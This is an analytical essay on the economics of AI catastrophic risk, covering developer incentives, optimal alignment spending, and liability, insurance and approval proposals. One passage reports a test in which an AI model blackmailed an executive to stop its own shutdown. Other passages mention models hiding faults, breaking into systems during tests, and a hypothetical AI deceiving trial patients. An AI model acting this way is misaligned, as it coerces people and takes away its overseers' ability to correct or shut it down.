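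Other developers give similar reasons. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to the AI that OpenAI and Google were building. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that AI from a democratic country is the only protection against AI from an authoritarian one. Obsolete, a publication about AI, describes the usual reasoning inside AI companies as a belief that someone less responsible will build AGI if their own company doesn't. This belief is the saviour premium, and it is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AGI for other reasons.

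Believing that the risk is large doesn't stop developers from building AI. This is evidence that fear of extinction won't be enough to keep them careful, but it doesn't fully refute Barnett, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a substantial risk even without competitors. Amodei has predicted enormous advances in biology and economic development. The call to slow down is better evidence for Shulman, because it suggests that Amodei would prefer a slower pace than Anthropic's current one.

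### Outsiders and rivals need different remedies

Barnett distinguished externalities from the knowledge problem because they call for different policies. A tax might help if AI imposes large costs on outsiders, but research would help more if nobody understands the risk. The race models add a third possibility, that competition pushes developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. One way to tell these problems apart is to ask what would happen if there were only one developer, or if everyone knew the true risk.

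| Problem | With only one developer | If everyone knew the true risk | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Remains | Remains | Taxes, liability, safety standards |
| A trap among rivals | Disappears | Remains | Agreements that rivals can check, sharing the winner's profits |
| Ignorance of the risk | Remains | Disappears | Research and testing |

The executive with $10 billion in shares had no rivals and knew the risk was exactly 1%, but would still have released the system. In Tan's model, by contrast, all the losses counted fall on the two sides themselves, and they still deploy too early.

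Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, running joint projects and merging teams. These steps would make a race less dangerous, but a single merged company would still choose the level of risk that suited its owners. The merger would give them no more reason to pay for the $1 billion precaution that was worth $3.4 trillion to Americans.

A tax or a strict safety standard would help with that, but if it applied only to American developers, it could slow them down enough for a less careful foreign rival to win. Outsiders might then face more risk than before, even though every American developer had become more careful.

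## How far is alignment spending from the social optimum?

A developer that ignores most of the harm from a catastrophe will probably spend too little on alignment, but the shortfall could be small or enormous. The shortfall is the difference between what society should spend and what it spends now. The right amount is hard to estimate because nobody can measure the risk, and current spending is hard to estimate because the leading AI companies publish little about it.

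In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known estimate of what the United States should spend.

### Jones's model

Jones treats the risk of extinction from AI much like the risk from a disease. Covid killed about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP (the value of everything the economy produces), mostly by staying home. Jones takes this as evidence that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. At $10 million per statistical life, an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

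In the model, a typical American divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI, usually for ten years. Then either AI kills everyone or people go on consuming. Spending is optimal when another dollar of safety is worth as much as the dollar of consumption it replaces.

Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. This gives:

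remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^g

Here g is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Each halving of the avoidable risk costs the same amount, as in Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of each year's GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
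| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Every row except the last counts only people alive today.

Jones also derives a test for whether to spend anything. It multiplies the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5) by the number of years of spending (10) and by what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The product is 3 at the baseline risk of 1%, but it would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%.

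Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the avoidable share of it from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the upper limit on the risk was raised to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of the runs.

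Optimal spending was zero when the risk was very small or when money did little to reduce it. A large risk does not justify spending on its own. If the risk were 2% but only a twentieth of it were avoidable, the test would give 0.6, and people would be better off spending the money on their own consumption. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that society should spend 1% of GDP.

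Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### Ten years of spending

The model seems to undercount the cost of the spending. In the baseline, Americans give up 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a total of about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

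The problem appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. Counting all ten years lowers the test result from 3 to 0.3 and reduces optimal spending at the baseline to zero. With the ranges Jones used in the main simulations, optimal spending would be zero in roughly 85% of runs instead of 33%.

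With Jones's other baseline values, some spending is still worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%. A tenfold higher risk would offset the tenfold higher cost, so optimal spending would be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But the questions covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, and they weren't limited to the next ten years. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* warns that such answers may reflect overconfidence and the way the survey framed its questions. It quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who criticized the framing.

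Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces risk matters just as much, and it may understate the effect of the first few billion dollars. In the baseline, the first $1 billion reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. If 340 million American lives are worth $10 million each, that reduction is worth about $380 million. The $1 billion would have to reduce the risk by 1 in 3.4 million to be worth its cost.

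This break-even figure is more useful than a share of GDP, because it applies to the next billion dollars whatever the total risk is. Some alignment research might easily pass the break-even test. The precaution in the earlier example, which cost $1 billion and lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, would pass by a factor of 3,400. The three-hundredth billion dollars might fail, because the best projects would already be funded.

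A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible might demand more benefit per dollar. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) pointed out that some charities save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. To match that, $1 billion of alignment research would have to save 200,000 expected lives. Counting everyone alive, it would need to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41,000. Governments normally use a different standard, comparing safety spending with what their own citizens would pay.

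Neither standard gives any weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

In practice, governments may value lives at less than $10 million when everyone is at risk. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines US spending on stopping asteroids. About $3 billion over ten years may have halved a very small risk, which implies that the government valued each American life at about $750,000. Chevalier doesn't conclude that this is the right value. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroids, so the spending may be low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

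### What people spend now

Philanthropists publish the most about their spending, which has grown quickly. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by philosopher Toby Ord, put that year's spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The table shows the four donors with the largest expected giving in 2026. The largest donor's figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses.

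| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security, and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI safety grants, mostly by donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | AI resilience, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety |
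| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between AI systems |

The eleven funders in the bulletin gave about $550 million in 2025, and their expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, with some grants counted twice. Much of this isn't alignment spending. For example, OpenAI says its foundation's plans include detecting disease outbreaks as well as testing AI models and funding research on preventing safety problems.

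Impatient_Longtermist compared Jones's results with an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. But Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. If spending were $1.8 billion, the same targets would be about 160 to 830 times higher. Even this range is unreliable, because it assumes Jones's percentages are correct and leaves out spending by governments and companies.

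Government money is harder to add up. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States began funding the field. Philanthropy has grown so much since then that the order may have reversed. Government institutes also spend money on testing models for dangerous abilities, which can show that a model needs better alignment but doesn't improve the alignment itself. The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research through The Alignment Project. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that the US government was keeping its asteroid spending for 2026 while cutting its spending on AI risk.

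The largest gap in the figures is the AI companies' own spending. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, but disbanded the team the following year.

An outside count in 2025 estimated that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had about 85 people working on technical safety. That is probably too low, because the count relied partly on guesswork and many people work on both safety and products. In an invented example where each company has 300 people on alignment, at $3 million per person per year including computing power, the three would spend $2.7 billion a year, more than all philanthropists combined. The example illustrates how far total spending could be from what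 donors report.

Even so, actual spending is almost certainly far below about $310 billion, or 1% of American GDP. Lashkari put all AI investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP in 2025, so Jones's 1% would have meant spending as much on safety as on all AI investment that year.

### Do customers already pay for alignment?

A model that ignores instructions or invents facts is a bad product, so developers have a commercial reason to spend on alignment that prevents this, even if they don't care about harm to third parties. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small model on people's judgments of its answers, and people preferred it to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

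But customers pay only for what they notice. Suppose an AI agent does serious damage once in every 10 million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of such damage each year, and may not consider the risk when choosing a model. If the developer's customers together give the agent 10 billion tasks a year, it does serious damage about 1,000 times a year.

Customers are even less likely to notice a failure that the model hides. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) describes a simulation in which an Anthropic model managed a company's email. The model discovered that an executive was having an affair and that the same executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. A business that used the same model only to sort its email would have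 had no reason to complain. It also couldn't easily have switched to a better model, since most other leading models usually blackmailed the executive in the same test.

A customer this year gains nothing from research to prevent future failures, such as work on controlling a model that won't exist until 2028. The developer might pay for that research if it expects to sell the later model, but a rival that skips the research can reach the market sooner.

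Even customers who fully understand the risk of extinction have little selfish reason to pay to reduce it. Buying from a more careful developer makes a customer only slightly safer, because one customer's business hardly changes what the industry does.

Commercial work can still reduce catastrophic risk. A tool that checks an agent's code for mistakes might also catch deliberate sabotage, and a developer that learns to make models follow instructions in difficult cases may need to spend less on the rarest cases. If enough commercial work had this effect, there would be no shortfall in alignment spending. But training a model until customers stop complaining could teach it to hide its faults.

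In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus presents alignment mostly as an ordinary product problem and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. This framing is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but it suggests the company expects investors to welcome alignment more when it helps sales.

### The cost of delay

Developers also don't capture most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI is similar, a model that earned its developer $10 billion a year would provide everyone else with about $445 billion in annual benefits, so delaying it by a month would cost them about $37 billion.

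The benefits that developers don't receive are also an externality, and they give developers too little reason to hurry. This could roughly offset the effect of the harm they ignore. Suppose a system would bring $10 trillion of benefits and $4 trillion of expected harm, and its developer would receive 2% of the benefits and bear 2% of the harm. The developer compares $200 billion with $80 billion and releases the system, which is also the better choice for society.

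The two externalities don't cancel out when the developer decides how much to spend on alignment, because the developer pays the full cost of a precaution but would bear only 2% of the harm it prevents. Even though the developer was right to release the system, it would turn down a $10 billion precaution worth $100 billion to society, because its own saving would be only $2 billion.

A month's delay can still be worthwhile. If it costs $37 billion, it has to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 92,000 to benefit Americans overall. But AI might also save lives. About 3 million Americans die each year, and if a new system would immediately halve that number, each month of delay would lead to 125,000 more deaths. The delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile.

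In earlier work, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer was 33% if extra income stayed fairly valuable as people got richer, but 2% or less if its value fell faster. If AI also halved death rates, people should accept a risk of about 25% even in the second case, because it makes little difference to them whether they die from cancer or from AI. *The AI Dilemma*, a commentary, extends this model to include growth from sources other than advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting large risks.

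All of this counts against alignment spending only to the extent that the spending causes delay. A company delays its next model when it moves computing power from training that model to testing the current one, but a grant to a university researcher delays nothing. If alignment research made it safe to release a system a year earlier, the uncaptured benefits would be a reason to spend more on the research.

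Lashkari doubts that reducing the risk can be neatly separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing it would also affect how fast AI develops. Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, money for alignment research would achieve little, as in the runs of Jones's model where the best amount to spend was zero.

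### Can more money buy more safety?

The available ideas limit what alignment spending can achieve. Chevalier points out that asteroid defense has a well-defined technology. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's path by hitting it with a spacecraft. Nobody has demonstrated a comparable defense against a superintelligent AI.

The main evidence that more money would help comes from funders. Coefficient Giving reports that it is finding many projects worth funding and that staff time limits it more than money does. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Twelve days after the first conversation, it also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

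A funder naturally believes in its own grants, and the size of a grant doesn't show how much it reduces the risk. Coefficient Giving treats grant totals only as a rough sign of progress. But it turns down good proposals to concentrate on the ones it thinks are most promising, which suggests that good ideas haven't run out at the current level of spending.

Alignment research might run out of experts long before spending reached $310 billion a year. That would be enough to pay 310,000 people $1 million each, and the field has nothing like that many experts. A sudden increase would mostly raise the pay of existing researchers. This would transfer money from funders to researchers, which isn't a loss to society, but it wouldn't make anyone safer unless it attracted more good people. Training them takes years. The best level of spending this year could therefore be a few times the current one,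 even if the best level in 2035 would be a hundred times as much.

Grants are also an incomplete measure of which ideas are short of money. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, though the field gets a lot of scientific attention. Companies such as Anthropic do much of that work themselves.

### Research that helps rivals

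Once a developer publishes a way to align its models, its rivals can use it for free. Suppose a technique would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in losses from accidents. It is worth $100 million to the industry, but no developer would pay for it alone. People outside the industry would benefit too, so spending falls even further short of the social optimum.

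Alignment research is what economists call a public good, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to charge them for it. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts it with research that makes models more capable, where the company that funds the work keeps much more of the profit.

A developer could keep an alignment technique secret and advertise a safer product. That would give it more reason to pay for the research, but its rivals' models would stay dangerous. When the danger is extinction, the developer has a selfish reason to publish, because a rival's mistake could kill the developer's own staff. The difficulty is getting anyone to pay for the research at all.

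Companies do pay for some public research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project and said that no single organization could make advanced AI safe (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). That is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

Countries have the same problem as companies. In Chevalier's example of asteroid defense, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing, although an asteroid could hit anywhere. Chevalier expects other countries to rely on American alignment research in the same way.

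### If a developer bears 10% or 1% of the loss

Gordon and Loeb's breach functions give a rough idea of how much these incentives could matter. The table uses the same starting values as the example of the firm that spent $60,000 or $30,000 to protect a customer list, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate any AI company's shortfall.

| Developer's share of the loss | Optimum if each halving of the risk costs more than the last | Optimum if each halving costs the same |
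|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times what it spends | 18 times |
| 1% | 25 times | 36 times |

If a developer bearing 1% of the loss spent $500 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk, the social optimum would be $12.5 billion to $18 billion a year. If it bore 10%, the optimum would be about $3.4 billion to $9 billion. The developer would be further from the optimum if most of the $500 million went to faults that customers notice.

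In Jones's model, with a 10% risk of extinction and all ten years of spending counted, the test gives 3 for society as a whole, and society should spend 15.8% of GDP. The test gives 0.3 for a developer that bears 10% of the loss and 0.03 for one that bears 1%, so neither would spend anything to reduce the risk. Since several developers do fund alignment research, they must either care about more than their own losses or think that the first few hundred million dollars do far more good than Jones assumed.

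## What could make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risk?

To make developers take the cost of a catastrophe into account, a remedy has to work even when the loss exceeds the developer's assets, when rivals are racing, and when no one survives to sue.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has one of the most detailed plans. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and extra damages for accidents that could have been much worse.

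### Strict liability

Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If the usual tests are inadequate, a developer that ran them all could cause great harm and owe no damages.

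Strict liability already applies to activities that stay dangerous no matter how careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of powerful AI the same way. A developer would then have a reason to delay a model it couldn't make safe, and to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) proposes a model law that would impose strict liability when the largest general-purpose models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. At $14.2 million per death, 100 deaths would come to about $1.4 billion, which a leading developer could probably pay. But strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has, and the law's thresholds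 would exclude many of the small accidents that matter most in Weil's plan.

### Damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court makes a defendant pay on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Weil would use them to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The harm is small enough for a court to compensate. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

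Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each victim should receive:

punitive damages = N × (C ÷ T) × (e ÷ E)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes so large that no one could collect damages. C is the victim's own loss, and T is the total loss courts could be expected to compensate. The last part, e ÷ E, measures how closely this injury is connected with the catastrophe, compared with the average injury.

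Suppose a system has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Counting only the 340 million Americans alive now, at $10 million each, extinction would cost $3.4 quadrillion, so N is $3.4 billion. The system also has a 10% chance of deceiving patients and causing $100 million of harm, which makes T $10 million. If that happens, and no other kind of near miss is possible, the patients together receive:

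$3.4 billion × ($100 million ÷ $10 million) × 1 = $34 billion

The developer also pays $100 million in compensation. Since it has a 10% chance of paying all this, its expected bill is $3.41 billion, the same as the expected harm from the extinction and the drug trial together.

Suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve both risks. If the developer only had to compensate the patients, the precaution would cut its expected bill by $5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. With punitive damages, the expected bill would fall by about $1.7 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. If the precaution halved the risk to patients but not the risk of extinction, T would fall to $5 million and the punitive damages would double to $68 billion, so the developer's expected bill would hardly change.

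A victim's share of the money depends partly on how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophe. Weil gives an injury a score of 1 if precautions that halved it would also halve the risk of catastrophe. If those precautions would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the score is 0.2, and a victim with the same loss would receive a fifth as much.

T has to be the loss a reasonable person would have expected when the developer released the system. Weil suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In this example, that would raise T to $100 million and cut the punitive damages to $3.4 billion. The developer would pay them only one time in ten, so it would bear only a tenth of the risk of extinction.

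### When near misses are rare or hidden

The plan works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The example has 100,000 near misses for every extinction. With 1,000 for every extinction, the developer would have to pay $3.4 trillion for each near miss, and with ten, $340 trillion. Weil said in an interview that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan, 2024). Weil's law review article used a limit of $1 trillion.

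A developer may be unable to pay for a large risk even if near misses are common. A 1% chance of extinction represents an expected loss of $34 trillion to Americans, and a developer worth $1 trillion can't pay that, even if it is divided among many lawsuits. The prospect of losing the whole company might stop the developer from releasing the system. But if it released the system anyway, cutting the risk to 0.9% would save it nothing, because it would still owe more than it is worth. A developer of that size could pay the full expected cost of an extinction risk only if the risk were no higher than about 1 in 3,400.

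Developers might also get rid of the near misses without making the system safer, for example through training that teaches a model to hide its faults. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants courts to look closely at how strongly each injury is connected with the catastrophe. But in the formula that connection only affects how victims share the money, so it doesn't help if there are no victims.

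A developer might hide near misses too. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, but a company that expected to pay billions for each incident might not search. The plan would probably need outside inspectors with access to the records and a legal duty to report incidents.

Weil's plan would also require large changes in American law. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are 340 times the compensation. Cristian Trout raises this constitutional problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) and doubts that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful.

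Juries would have to estimate the risk of extinction, on which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate if their errors average out. But the errors average out only if developers can pay the awards that are too high.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay one another's unpaid damages. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. When one fails, the others in that state pay into a guaranty fund that covers its customers' claims.

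Suppose that five developers are worth $1 trillion each and one of them causes a $10 trillion loss. It could pay at most 10% of the loss alone, but the five could pay 50% together. The measure described earlier, which costs $2 billion and halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a loss, would save that developer $500 million and its rivals $2 billion. The developer still wouldn't buy it alone. But the five together would gain $500 million after paying for it, so the rivals would have a reason to help pay.

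Developers would also have a reason to share alignment techniques, since each would save money when a rival's model became safer. This could help with research that no single developer wants to fund.

Shared liability helps less with larger disasters. The five developers could pay only 5% of a $100 trillion loss, and nothing after human extinction. When a commenter suggested spreading liability among everyone involved in an accident, Weil replied that this would increase the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

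Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer that doubled its alignment spending would owe as much as before, unless the formula also measured how careful developers are.

Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to pay for some of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the company that caused the disaster has used up its own assets. Another option is to treat the rivals' money as a loan that the company must repay. Neither approach gives a company that would have gone bankrupt anyway more reason to take risks, because its victims already bear the losses it can't pay for.

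The plan also needs rivals to work together, which might conflict with competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption, which could be hard to get. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a post in which Senator Josh Hawley attacks AI executives for wanting an antitrust exemption and says they should be liable instead.

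### Insurance on the nuclear model

American nuclear power plants already combine compulsory insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator has to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain serious accidents, but only up to a cap. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue the developer but not its customers or suppliers. Insurers could then offer more cover, because they wouldn't have to reserve money for several defendants in the same accident.

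A cap may reduce a developer's reasons to be careful. In the same example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, a $20 billion cap would lower the developer's own expected loss from $1 billion to $20 million. A measure that halved the risk would then save the developer $10 million instead of $500 million. The cap would in effect subsidize risky development at the victims' expense.

Trout replies that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. That is a good answer for a company worth $20 billion, but a $20 billion cap would protect 98% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Weil argues that the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Trout also argues that AI's benefits to other people justify keeping premiums affordable, but a direct subsidy for useful research could reward those benefits without reducing what developers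 pay for accidents.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout asks whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most of which insurers could cover. Anthropic probably could with the money it has on hand. Compulsory insurance might still help by giving an insurer a say in whether a model is safe enough. Weil would require companies to persuade an insurer to cover dangerous models at an affordable price before training or releasing them.

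No private insurer can cover extinction, so Trout suggests that the government charge for the risk instead. A premium based on American lives would be $3.4 billion for a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction. The developer would save $1.7 billion by halving the risk, even if no near miss occurred. Nobody would be left to collect on the policy, so this part of the premium would be a tax. The government would have to estimate the risk without waiting for an accident, and a mistake could make the tax far too high or too low.

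### Why charging for actual damage isn't enough

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that a charge like Pigou's tax can fail for AI because developers and the public may disagree about the risk.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion. The regulator expects it to cause $15 billion of harm to others, but the developer expects only $5 billion. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it still expects to come out $5 billion ahead, so it releases the system. It would do this even if it could afford to pay damages of any size.

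A $15 billion tax charged beforehand would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing expected harm can lead to too much experimentation. An optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator and lower the tax on the full release, so it may expose too many people to the trial. The regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, so it can't adjust the tax precisely to prevent this.

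The paper recommends approval in two stages. First, the regulator either allows the release or requires a trial and decides how many people may take part. After seeing the trial results, it either allows a full release or makes the developer withdraw the system. Britain's financial regulator began letting companies test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted similar programs. Governments have also tested self-driving cars in limited areas.

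Approval doesn't depend on the developer's assets, and it can prevent an extinction if the trial reveals the danger. In the model, withdrawing a system ends its harm. But a dangerous AI system might behave well until after its approval, or cause irreversible damage during the trial. Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already broken into real systems during tests, a regulator would have to test the most dangerous abilities in isolation before letting even a few members of the public use a system.

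The paper also judges policies by society's beliefs about the risk. If the developer's optimism is correct, requiring approval will delay or block useful systems. Weil thinks regulators don't yet know which rules would make powerful AI safe, and that liability would make use of developers' greater expertise. But Weil accepts that governments may need an approval system like the one for new drugs if near misses are unlikely.

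### Racing rivals and foreign developers

In Tan's example of a race, each side was $360 billion better off deploying first than letting its rival go first. If each side expected to pay more than $360 billion in damages or taxes for deploying, both would rather wait. But if only one side had to pay, the other would still deploy.

| Proposal | If the loss exceeds the developer's assets | If rivals race | If nobody survives |
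|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Fails | Helps if all rivals face it | Fails |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Works if near misses are common and the risk is small | Helps if all rivals face them | Works under the same conditions |
| Shared liability | Works up to the industry's combined assets | Gives members a reason to check one another | Fails |
| Capped insurance | Works only up to the cap | Helps little if the cap is low | Fails |
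| Government premium for the risk | Works if the developer can pay the premium | Helps if all rivals pay | Works if the estimate of the risk is good |
| Approval after testing | Works if tests reveal the danger | Works if all rivals need approval | Works if tests reveal the danger |

*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) warns that developers might move to countries with weaker laws. American victims could still sue a foreign developer but might collect nothing if it had few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Such treaties wouldn't help much if a government ran the AI project itself, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and their officials respond more to politics than to damages.

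### The turn toward liability in Washington

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough. Marcus supports liability but sees no reason for it to replace regulation.

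Congress has passed none of the proposals below. The closest thing to a federal rule is an October 9 statement in which the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force threatened consequences but did not specify them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies.

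Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill includes both criminal and civil liability. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. This resembles a negligence rule, so victims might still struggle to show which limits were reasonable.

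Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue.

An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Federal and state attorneys general could sue, as could private victims, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) called the bill unlikely to pass as written.

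Other senators discussed a "duty of care" that wouldn't depend on a lawsuit after an accident. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a plan that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. The government could also block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The same draft would have overridden state AI laws, so it could have removed some protections while adding others.

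The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The evaluators and limits would apply even if a developer couldn't afford to pay damages.

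Penalties in these bills have to be large to affect a leading developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill with fines of at least $1 million a day for skipping federal evaluations. At the minimum rate, a year's fines would be $365 million, less than 0.04% of the value of a $1 trillion company. A company that size might choose to pay the fines if skipping the evaluations let it release a model a few weeks before its rivals.

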